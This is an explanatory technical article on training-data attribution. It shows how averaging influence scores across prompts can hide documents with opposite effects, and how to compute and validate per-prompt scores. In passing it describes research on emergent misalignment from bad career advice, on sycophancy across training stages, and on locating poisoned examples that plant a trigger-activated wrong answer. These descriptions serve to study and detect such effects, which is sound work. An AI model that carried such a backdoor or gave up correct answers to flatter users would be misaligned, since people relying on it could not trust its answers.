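# How averaging attribution scores over prompts hides opposite effects of training documents

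## How an averaged score hides opposite effects

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a training set contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Here, "document" means any training item, such as a web page, a labelled photograph or a sample conversation. In principle, researchers could measure a document's effect by removing it, training the model again, and comparing the two models. Doing this for every document in a large training set would take too much computation, so they estimate the effect, often with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) brought into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

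The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes effects that range from a single prediction to the entire test distribution. A disposition is a tendency that shows only over many prompts, such as how often a model refuses or flatters, so it lies towards the broad end of this range.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured one such disposition in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on subjects far from careers, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. They asked the model 44 questions, collected ten answers to each, and had a second model grade every answer from 0 to 9. They counted answers graded below 3 as misaligned and measured the disposition as the percentage of misaligned answers, which was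 about 45%. They then gave each training example a single score for its estimated effect across all the questions.

A single score per training example is convenient and, for some purposes, appropriate, but it is in effect an average over 44 questions. If that average is near zero, the example may have had no effect, or it may have had large effects in opposite directions on different questions, which cancelled out.

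### Influence scores

Koh and Liang asked what would happen to a model's parameters if one training point counted very slightly more in the training loss. The chain rule then turns that change in parameters into a change in anything one can measure on the model. For prompt i and document j the result is

```
Y_ij = − ∇f_i(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z_j, θ)
```

where θ stands for the trained parameters, L(z_j, θ) for the loss on document j, and f_i(θ) for the behaviour on prompt i, say the log-odds that the model refuses. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

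The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss on document j, so −∇L points in the direction that extra training on document j moves the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ rescales this movement, shrinking it in directions where the overall training loss rises steeply and enlarging it where that loss is nearly flat. The remaining factor, ∇f, is the direction in which the behaviour on prompt i increases. The influence score is positive if the rescaled movement goes in that direction and negative if it goes the other way.

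*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. It states the formula for any measurable quantity f, which need not be a loss. The choice of f affects what the sign of a score means. Much of the literature is concerned with prediction quality, so *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* defines influence as positive when a document improves that quality. A disposition such as refusing more often is neither better nor worse in itself, so a positive score means only that more weight on the document increases the behaviour.

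Removing a document is the same kind of change with the opposite sign. Koh and Liang treat it as a weight change of −1/n, where n is the number of training points. Other work starts every document at a weight of 1 and sets the weight to 0 on removal, so the predicted effect of removal is minus the score. The two scales differ by the same factor for every document, so choosing one over the other doesn't change the scores' signs or ratios.

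These estimates are good where the theory's assumptions hold. Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits without each of the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on a test image, one at a time, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Grosse and colleagues explain that neural networks break the assumptions because many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. They therefore compute a damped variant that describes the response only near the trained parameters.

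In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiated through the entire training run without using the Hessian, which gives a metagradient. They dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and retrained. Their predicted losses correlated with the true ones at 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For language models, estimates that need less compute have a more mixed record. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Real scores therefore contain error, sometimes a lot of it. But averaging hides opposite effects even when the scores are exact, and this is easier to see with exact scores.

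### From a table to a single row

The influence matrix Y contains the scores for all prompts and documents, with one row for each of k prompts and one column for each of n documents. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, define it as the derivative of all k measurements with respect to all n document weights. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, computed a full table of a related kind for image classifiers. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each of the 10,000 test images, they then fitted a row of 50,000 weights that predicts the network's output on that image from which training images were present.

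The averaged score of document j is the mean of its column:

```
a_j = (Y_1j + Y_2j + … + Y_kj) / k
```

Many researchers compute this row of averages directly and never see the table. *Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI* (2024) scores each training point against a whole validation group at once, which is possible because influence adds up over test points. The paper argues that scoring every pair separately takes too much computation, and that a score for a single test point may be a poor estimate when the training data are noisy. Chen and colleagues show that one backward pass through training can return any chosen weighted sum of rows, so the average takes one pass, while computing the full table exactly, row by row, takes k.

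Saving compute is not always the reason for averaging. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes a procedure that computes the influence of every training sample on every evaluation sample, then discards those individual scores by averaging them across the evaluation set into one rating per training sample.

### Four prompts and four documents

Suppose the disposition is refusal. Prompts P1 and P2 ask about explosives; P3 and P4 ask about the side effects of medicines. Document 1 is a transcript in which an assistant turns down a question about bomb-making and then answers a frank medical one. More weight on it makes the model refuse more on P1 and P2 and less on P3 and P4. With invented scores for three further documents, the influence matrix is:

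| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| P2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| P3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P4 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The averages in the table's bottom row do not distinguish document 1 from document 3, or document 2 from document 4. Documents 1 and 3 both average 0, but document 1 has the largest entries in the table, positive on some prompts and negative on others, while document 3 has no effect. Documents 2 and 4 both average 1, but document 2 raises refusal a little on every prompt, while document 4 raises it twice as much on the explosives prompts and does not change it on the medical ones.

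A short piece of algebra measures how much has gone missing. Take one column with entries y_1 to y_k and mean m, and write each entry as the mean plus a deviation, y_i = m + (y_i − m). Squaring and adding up gives

```
Σ y_i²  =  k·m²  +  2m·Σ(y_i − m)  +  Σ(y_i − m)²
```

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is k times the variance v of the column (dividing by k, not k − 1). What remains is

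```
Σ y_i²  =  k·m²  +  k·v
```

A column's sum of squares equals k·m² + k·v, where k is the number of prompts, m is the document's average score, and v is the variance of its scores across prompts. Replacing every row of the matrix with the average row keeps k·m² and loses k·v.

| | Sum of squares | Kept (4 × mean²) | Lost (4 × variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Document 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
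| Document 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All documents | 76 | 8 | 68 |

The retained share is the kept total divided by the whole, here 8/76, or about 10.5%. It runs from 0, when every column averages to zero, to 1, when all the rows are identical. The lost 89.5% has a simple structure here, because the matrix has only two distinct rows. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into patterns, and two of these patterns would be enough to rebuild this one.

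A low retained share is a reason to check the table for reversals, but it doesn't show that there are any. If each of k prompts depends on a different document, with a score of 1 for that document and 0 for all others, then no document lowers the behaviour on any prompt, but the retained share is only 1/k. When all rows have the same length, the retained share equals 1/k plus (1 − 1/k) times the average cosine between different rows, where the cosine measures how closely two rows point in the same direction. For 44 such rows with an average cosine of 0, the share would be about 2.3%, so a reported share means little without the number of prompts. Random error in the scores also lowers the share if the errors on different prompts are independent, because they mostly cancel in the mean but remain in the individual entries.

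Squaring also gives large entries a lot of weight. Without document 1, the retained share in the example would be 8/12, or 67%. Whole rows can dominate in the same way when the model's behaviour is more sensitive to training data on some prompts than on others. One remedy is to scale every row to the same length first, though here that only changes the share from 10.5% to 10.3%.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, call the two hazards compensation, when opposing contributions cancel in an averaged influence score, and dominance, when a few large scores outweigh the rest. As an alternative to the mean, they let each validation sample vote for the training examples with the lowest influence on it. They tested this on language-understanding benchmarks with injected noise, removing the worst-scoring 30% of the training data and retraining. For Mistral 7B, voting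 gave better accuracy than averaging on most datasets with two of three ways of computing influence, and worse accuracy with the third. The gain might not come from avoiding cancellation across prompts, because their averages also run over the network's layers and the voting scheme also ignores samples the model got wrong.

### The question an average answers

The averaged score a_j is still exactly the influence of document j on F, the mean behaviour over the k prompts, because the derivative of a mean is the mean of the derivatives. To first order, removing document j changes F by −a_j.

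In the example, removing document 1 lowers the refusal measure by 4 on P1 and P2 and raises it by 4 on P3 and P4. The mean doesn't change, as the document's score of 0 predicts. Removing either document 2 or document 4 lowers the mean by 1. A developer who cares only about the mean over these four prompts can treat documents 2 and 4 as interchangeable and leave document 1 in place. The full table gives that developer no more useful information, at least to first order.

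The fine-tuning experiments of Paulo and colleagues support this. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the career-advice data lowered misalignment from 45% to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. They also sorted the training examples into ten bins by score and trained a separate model on each bin. The model trained on the lowest bin had a misalignment rate 20 percentage points below the random baseline, and the model trained on the highest bin had a rate 20 points above it. These scores predicted the average well, as they were meant to.

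The guarantee depends on averaging the right quantity. Suppose the scores in the example measure log-odds of refusal, but the disposition of interest is the refusal rate, and the model refuses P1 and P2 half the time and P3 and P4 99% of the time. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.25 times at one half and about 0.01 times at 99%. Document 1's scores of +4 and −4 then become about +1 and −0.04 on the probability scale, so they average about 0.48, although they average 0 in log-odds.

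Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence has no meaning until one specifies the behaviour, the intervention on the data and the training process. In a controlled test on images of clothing, they got substantially different rankings of the training data when they measured a raw output score instead of the loss. They computed the effects exactly, so approximation error could not explain the difference. They also found signs that averaging dilutes effects within a single response. They fine-tuned a language model on science questions, some with planted wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations, then scored the training examples by the loss averaged over every token of a response. Those scores were worse at finding the wrong answers than the mismatched explanations, probably because the answer takes up few of the tokens.

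### Questions it does not answer

Cancellation becomes an error when someone uses an averaged score to answer a different question, such as which documents shape the behaviour on which prompts. In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give each training example a separate score for each class. In one artificial dataset, two classes overlapped so that a simple classifier could improve on one only by getting worse on the other. The scores fell roughly along a straight line, positive for one class and negative for the other, and were largest for examples near the boundary between the classes. Scores like these largely cancel when added together, so the examples that most affect each class can appear to affect neither.

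Nahin and colleagues then checked their class-by-class scores on real image and text data. They removed the most helpful or most harmful tenth of the training examples for each class and retrained. Predicted influence and actual change in accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.8, both for the targeted class and for the others. These experiments used classifiers, and a class is much more clearly defined than a prompt, but the results show that the individual scores behind an average can predict real effects.

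There are hints that a single disposition in a language model can be a mixture of behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of giving up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, in 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Every base model deferred to claims already in the prompt, before any training as an assistant. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint. Yao and colleagues compared training stages and did not score individual documents, so they did not show that any document pushes the two behaviours in opposite directions. Still, averaging scores over both kinds of prompt would treat sycophancy as coming from one pool of data, when it seems to have at least two origins.

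An average over training runs can mislead similarly. The same data can produce different models when the random starting point or the order of the data changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) identifies training examples that drastically change the spread of outcomes across runs without necessarily changing the mean.

The other question concerns a change in the mix of prompts. Users will send prompts in different proportions from those chosen for the evaluation set. If prompt i makes up a share p_i of the mix, the relevant score for document j is the weighted sum p_1·Y_1j + … + p_k·Y_kj, which equals the ordinary average when all the shares are equal. In the example, let s be the combined share of the explosives prompts P1 and P2, divided equally between them, with the medical prompts sharing the rest. Document 1 then scores 8s − 4, document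 4 scores 2s, and documents 2 and 3 stay at 1 and 0.

| Share of P1 and P2 | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |

Removing document 1 leaves the mean unchanged only when prompts are split evenly between explosives and medicines. If four in five users ask about explosives, removing it lowers the mean by 2.4, more than removing any other document would. It ranks first once s, the share of explosives prompts, passes two thirds. If four in five ask about medicines, removing it raises the mean by 2.4. Document 3's average score is zero at every split. Documents 2 and 4 also differ when the split is uneven, and document 4 has the larger effect when 80% of prompts are about explosives.

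The scores for a new mix of prompts can be calculated from the matrix with one multiplication. The averages alone are not enough, because a document that scores 0 under an even split could have any score under another mix.

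## Computing a separate score for every prompt and document

### What to measure on each prompt

Each row of the influence matrix starts from f_i, the measurement of the behaviour on prompt i. Gradient methods need f_i to change smoothly with the model's parameters. A sampled answer either is or isn't a refusal, so researchers use a smoother measurement instead, and their choice determines what the row measures.

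A simple choice is the log-probability of a fixed completion, such as "I can't help with that". The row then contains each document's influence on that exact wording. A document full of polite apologies could score high by making the opening words more likely, even if it doesn't make the model refuse more often. A document that teaches the model to refuse with different wording could get a negative score.

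Subtracting the log-probability of a helpful answer from that of a refusal partly solves this problem, because anything that raises both log-probabilities equally, such as more fluent English, cancels out. A positive entry means that the document makes this refusal more likely relative to this helpful answer, so the row still depends on which two texts the researcher picked.

The choice of what to measure in the model's output can greatly affect the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that a trigger in certain contexts made it give a particular wrong answer, then tried to find the poisoned training examples. One gradient method had an average precision of 0.87 when they measured the raw score of the answer token, 0.78 when they measured its lead over the strongest competing answer, and 0.48 when they measured the loss over the whole response. Random guessing had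 0.11. Removing the tenth of the data that ranked highest by the answer token's raw score cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

For a disposition such as flattery, no single token or sentence carries the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues therefore used the judge's grades in their study of emergent misalignment. They subtracted each question's mean grade from the grades of its ten answers and used the results to weight the answers' gradients. In simplified form, with m answers y_r and grades s_r,

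```
∇f_i  ≈  (1/m) · Σ_r (s_r − mean grade) · ∇ log p(y_r | prompt i)
```

Up to a constant factor, this estimates the gradient of the average grade the model would receive on the prompt. Suppose higher grades mean more of the behaviour and four answers get 8, 8, 2 and 2. Subtracting the mean of 5 gives weights of +3, +3, −3 and −3, so the gradient reflects how the high-graded answers differ from the low-graded ones. Without the subtraction, all four weights would be positive, and the gradient would mostly reflect what the answers share, such as giving advice in English.

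Each entry in such a row is a document's influence on the expected grade of the model's own answers. The estimate is noisy with only ten answers. If all ten get the same grade, every weight is zero and so is every entry in the row, even though some documents may well affect the behaviour on that prompt.

Many attribution tools measure loss, which falls as a completion becomes more likely. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which examines how Wikipedia advocacy shapes the values of language models, uses one such tool, so its most negative scores mark the documents that most support the completion. A positive score means that a document raises the behaviour only after the signs are flipped.

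The other detail is whether to measure log-probability or log-odds. For a token with probability p, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction, but at p = 0.99 the log-probability gradient is one hundredth as long. If the measurement covers a single token, switching between them rescales a row of scores without changing any signs. In a longer completion, the factor differs from token to token, so switching changes the tokens' relative weights and may change some signs.

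Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and searched for the documents it had learned them from. In one test, a dot product of ordinary loss gradients found 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and also keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. Keeping only those tokens suits a search for supporting evidence but would be a poor choice for finding reversals, because it discards the tokens through which a document makes the behaviour less likely.

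### Estimating how the model responds to a document

The influence formula combines the prompt's gradient with a prediction of how the parameters would change if a document were given extra weight. Estimators differ mainly in how they compute that prediction.

Gradient similarity ignores the Hessian and compares the prompt's gradient directly with the document's. This is accurate if giving the document extra weight has the same effect as one small step of plain gradient descent from the finished model. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two common variants. TracIn adds up the gradients' dot products over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. LESS uses the cosine, which ignores gradient size, so that long answers do not dominate.

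EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, building each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It still assumes that training ended near an optimum. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that fitting EK-FAC on more data doesn't remove the error introduced by this factorisation, and that it covers only linear and convolutional layers.

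An alternative method avoids the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings close to the trained model and recording the loss on every document and every prompt. A document gets a positive score for a prompt if the behaviour tends to be stronger in settings where the document's loss is lower. One set of samples gives the whole matrix of scores, but sampling well near the trained parameters of a large neural network is difficult.

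MAGIC differentiates the training run, so it needs no assumption about an optimum. Ilyas and Engstrom assume that training consists of differentiable steps and that small changes in the data weights don't make the gradient jump. They also assume that the random starting point and the order of the data stay fixed, so the scores describe one particular model. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instructions, predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.97.

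MAGIC is harder to apply to longer training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an 86-million-parameter model trained from scratch for about 30,500 steps. The computation overflowed, leaving 45% of the scores without a finite value. Clipping removed the overflow, but the scores still predicted the results of retraining poorly. Over windows of 100 steps on a somewhat larger model, the scores predicted those results well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Even in these windows, however, the rankings of individual text blocks correlated at 0.09 or less between runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. A reversal in one such matrix could therefore reflect the particular run rather than the data.

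Datamodels, the linear fits to many retrained models, use no derivatives. They assume that the effects of documents roughly add up, and they describe the training procedure's average behaviour rather than a single model.

Researchers usually test these estimators with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the correlation between predicted and actual changes when they retrain without random subsets of the data. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured an LDS of 0.06 for gradient dot products and 0.39 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Chen and colleagues measured 0.995 for exact metagradients on a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned for 256 steps. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-2 test left out half the data and averaged over several retrained models, while Chen and colleagues removed 1% and kept all randomness fixed.

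For a disposition, Paulo and colleagues found only a small gap between EK-FAC and cosine similarity when they filtered the data by a single score per example. This suggests that cosine similarity may be a reasonable substitute when EK-FAC takes too much compute, but the comparison only tests averages, and the scores for individual pairs of prompts and documents could still be much less accurate.

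### Why one more prompt can be cheap or expensive

The chain rule splits the influence matrix into two factors, which Chen and colleagues write as

```
Y = VᵀJ
```

Column i of V is the gradient of the measurement on prompt i with respect to the final parameters. Column j of J describes how those parameters change as document j gets more weight. In the influence-function formula, it is −H⁻¹∇L(z_j). Y_ij is the dot product of these two columns.

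With a billion parameters and 100,000 documents, J would have 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to write out. Backward differentiation computes vᵀJ for any vector v without forming J. MAGIC does this with REPLAY, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Each replay works backwards through the training run and takes about as much compute as the training itself.

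If v is a weighted sum of prompt gradients, the replay returns the same weighted sum of rows, which is why the average costs no more than a single row. In the earlier example with two explosives prompts and two medical ones, weights of ¼, ¼, −¼ and −¼ would give

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explosives minus medical | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

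Document 1 stands out in the contrast. Adding the two lines gives the row for each explosives prompt, and subtracting the second from the first gives the row for each medical prompt. Two replays therefore recover all four rows. This works because the researcher already knew which prompts to contrast. Two algorithms by Chen and colleagues, MAGE and SPELL, choose the combinations automatically.

Chen and colleagues tested these algorithms against exact matrices, which they computed using a separate replay for each row. This took 12,400 replays in all, with 1,000 for each of ten image classifiers and 600 for each of four small language models. It was possible because the models were small or the fine-tuning was short.

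Forward differentiation instead starts with a change to the data, such as extra weight on every document from one website, and computes how the parameters respond. The dot product of that response with each prompt's gradient gives the website's influence on that prompt. Comparing a handful of data sources across thousands of prompts takes much less computation this way than computing every row. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses forward derivatives to precompute a summary of training, which can be used to predict the model's output on a new prompt after a chosen subset of the data is deleted. The method's error guarantee depends on a stability assumption that Gunn checked only on a very small model.

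Gradient similarity and projected influence functions also keep the compute for each extra prompt low, by reusing document gradients. They build J from these gradients, which are taken at the finished model or a few checkpoints. The gradients do not depend on the prompt, so researchers can compute them once, compress them and store them. Each further prompt then needs its own gradient and one dot product per document. Park, Georgiev and colleagues used this approach in *TRAK*, which compresses gradients by random projection, because accurate methods based on retraining could require thousands of trained models.

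Building the store still takes a lot of compute. It requires one or two extra passes over the training set, according to *Traceprop* (2026), which is often more compute than the fine-tuning itself. *Traceprop* proposes saving the gradients during training, which computes them anyway.

| Estimator | Main assumption | Work for one more prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Extra weight acts like one small gradient step | One gradient, then dot products with stored document gradients |
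| EK-FAC | Training ended near an optimum; curvature factorises within each layer | A pass over the document gradients, which several prompts can share |
| Metagradients | Training is smooth and its randomness fixed | One replay of training |
| Datamodels | Effects of documents roughly add up | Running the prompt through every trained model, then a regression |

### What real matrices have cost

EK-FAC works with full-size document gradients, which are usually too big to store, so it has to recompute them. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to score 100,000 web documents, each cut to 300 tokens, against 100 prompts. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, each prompt took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs. The full matrix of ten million entries therefore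 took roughly 1,600 GPU-hours, or a little over half a GPU-second per entry. Doing this for all six models took about 18 days, which was the most their resources allowed.

They also estimate that 1,000 prompts and a billion documents would take about 20 days on 1,024 newer H200 GPUs. That seems too low by a factor of 100. Scaling up their time per prompt, and assuming as they do that an H200 is 3.27 times as fast as a V100, gives about 2,000 days.

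Their 100 prompts cover general topics rather than a single disposition. They also ranked documents by the absolute value of each score, which made sense for comparing influence with text similarity. But this ranks documents that strongly support a response as high as those that strongly oppose it, so finding reversals would require the original signed scores.

Stored gradients are much faster to query, but storage becomes the limit. A projected gradient for one layer is a small matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. LoRIF approximates it by the product of one column and one row, so it stores d₁ + d₂ numbers instead of d₁ × d₂. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same representation to trace the loss of safety training, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

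Li, Le and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGRA, a method that stores the whole projected matrix. On GPT-2 small, LoGRA spent 96% of its query time loading gradients from disk. The compressed format cut the total from 211 seconds to 11, and a low-rank approximation of the Hessian cut it to 7. For two larger models they scored every fine-tuning example against 1,000 prompts:

| Model and method | Storage | Query time | Tail-patch score |
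|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| Olmo3-7B, LoRIF, same projection size | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| Olmo3-7B, LoRIF, larger projection | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.26% |

With 2.2 million examples for Olmo3-7B, the 36-second query covers 2.2 billion entries. That time excludes building the store, which requires computing a gradient for every example.

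Another drawback is lower accuracy. On GPT-2 small, the best LoRIF setting had an LDS of 0.34, against 0.39 for EK-FAC, which took 20 hours to answer the queries. The retraining that LDS requires took too much compute for the larger models, so Li, Le and colleagues used the tail-patch score instead. They trained each model for one more step on the highest-scoring documents and measured how much the probability of the target text rose. This doesn't test whether documents with negative scores make the behaviour less likely. A claim about reversals depends on that too, and it remains untested at that scale.

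### Putting rows on the same scale

Rows can differ greatly in norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). In the exact matrices of Chen and colleagues, the row norms spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude for the image classifiers and 7.4 for the language models. The quarter of the rows with the largest norms held 99% of the total squared influence for the image classifiers and 77% for the language models. Much of this variation probably comes from the (1 − p) factor, because the study measured losses, whose gradients nearly vanish when the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1.

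Short rows contain real signal. For the image classifiers, the exact scores had an LDS of 0.88 on the shortest quarter of rows and 0.92 on the longest quarter. Without rescaling, the prompts with short rows would have almost no effect on any average or summary of the matrix. A researcher can identify these prompts before computing any influence scores, because ranking prompts by gradient length gave almost the same order as ranking them by row length.

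Dividing each row by its norm gives every prompt equal weight and keeps every sign. Some methods also subtract the row's mean, as BIDS does when it selects training data. This changes the meaning of a sign. Take two prompts and four documents, with invented scores:

| | Document A | Document B | Document C | Document D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, raw | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, raw | 2 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
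| Prompt 1, divided by norm | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Prompt 2, divided by norm | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.59 | −0.74 |
| Prompt 1, minus mean | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, minus mean | 4 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

Document A raises the behaviour on both prompts, but after subtraction it looks like a reversal because it raises the behaviour on prompt 1 less than the average document does. Document B has opposite effects on the two prompts, with raw scores of 3 and −1, but after subtraction it scores 1 on both. A negative score after subtraction means only that the document's effect is below the average for that prompt, so the document may still raise the behaviour.

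The normalised scores of Kreer and colleagues are correlations, so computing them also involves subtracting a mean. They avoid this problem because that mean is taken over sampled parameter settings, not over documents, so the scores keep their signs. Cosine similarity keeps signs too, but it divides by the length of each document's gradient, so the entries no longer give the effect of adding the same extra weight to each document.

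Subtracting a row's mean does little harm when the mean is already close to zero, as Chen and colleagues found in their matrices. The sum of a row is the effect of giving every document more weight at once. This effect is zero at an exact optimum of the training loss, because the document gradients cancel. It is also nearly zero for exact metagradients through Adam, a common optimiser that rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, because multiplying all the document weights by the same number has almost no effect. With gradient similarity or EK-FAC after a short fine-tuning run, the row means may not be close to zero, so they need checking before they are subtracted.

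With Adam, even a raw negative score can be partly relative. In the career-advice experiments, which used Adam, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the examples raised misalignment, as if those examples suppressed it. But when Paulo and colleagues trained a model on only the lowest-scoring 5%, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, although the original model very rarely gave such answers. These examples make the model worse when used alone, but in the full dataset they dilute others that would make it even worse.

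## Telling real reversals from noise

Noise alone can produce both positive and negative entries in a document's column of the influence matrix, so mixed signs are not enough to show a reversal. Suppose the scores are pure noise, independent of one another and equally likely to be positive or negative. With 100 prompts, the chance that a document's scores all have the same sign is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or practically zero, so every document will appear to raise the behaviour on some prompts and lower it on others.

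The retained share cannot distinguish real reversals from noise either, because noise alone can make it small. If a column contains k independent noise scores with mean zero and variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. Replacing each score with that average keeps an expected k × σ²/k = σ² of an expected total of kσ², so the expected retained share is 1/k, or 1% for 100 prompts.

### Where the errors come from

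An influence score can be wrong because the estimator is inaccurate, because training is random, or because the researcher measured the behaviour on an unsuitable completion.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measured the LDS of several estimators on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. The average LDS over 50 queries was 0.98 for MAGIC, which computes exact metagradients, 0.26 for EK-FAC, and 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses gradients to save storage. Repeating the calculation doesn't reduce an estimator's error, because the same estimator applied to the same model gives the same wrong score.

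Even implementation details can affect the rankings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, applied K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, to one model in three ways. Two of them ranked training sentences almost identically for a given query, with correlations of at least 0.90. The third, which approximates the query gradients so that it can score many queries at once, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other two.

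Randomness in training adds a different error. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small network on handwritten zeros and ones from several random starting points. For each of 200 test images, they scored the 1,000 training images in each run and compared the scores between runs. The average correlation was 0.78 for TracIn and 0.02 for influence functions. When they measured each training image's effect directly, by removing it and retraining, the correlation was only 0.04.

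The order of the training data alone can change a score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the positions of just two images of the same digit between runs. One of the images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

The choice of completion also matters. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a short fine-tuning run and then reinforcement learning to make a language model answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He compared the gradient of the answer word in the model's responses with two measurements of the behaviour. One measured the word where the model actually produced it, and the other measured it at the start of an artificial reply. Across three training runs, the cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with the real context,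 but −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 with the artificial one. In the third run, the choice of completion changed the sign. Sampling more completions from the model reduces the random part of this error, but it doesn't help if the researcher scores text that the model would never write.

### A reversal in noisy scores

Suppose a document has a true influence of +0.5 on 50 prompts and −0.5 on another 50, and each estimated score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each score then has about a 69% chance of having the right sign, so on average about 31 of the 100 signs are wrong.

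The mean of 50 scores is much more precise. Its standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14, so each group's true mean of 0.5 or −0.5 lies about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The table compares this document with one that has no effect on any prompt, giving expected values and standard errors:

| | Real reversal | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive entries out of 100 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Averaged score | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.10 |
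| Share of squared scores kept by the average | 0.8% | 1% |
| Mean over the first 50 prompts | 0.5 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0.14 |
| Mean over the other 50 prompts | −0.5 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0.14 |

A researcher can tell the two documents apart only by their group means, and only because the groups are known in advance. If the researcher instead sorts the prompts by the sign of the scores, the document with no effect will have a mean of about +0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. By the same calculation, this apparent reversal is 5.6 standard errors, more than the real one.

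A large training set also produces false reversals by chance. Suppose a researcher counts a document as a reversal if its two group means have opposite signs and each lies at least two standard errors from zero. Among 100,000 documents with no effect, about 100 would pass this test. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would reduce that number to less than one, but the real reversal in the example would then pass only about half the time.

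These calculations assume that the errors on different prompts are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of a mean over g prompts is

```
(σ²/g) · (1 + (g − 1)·ρ)
```

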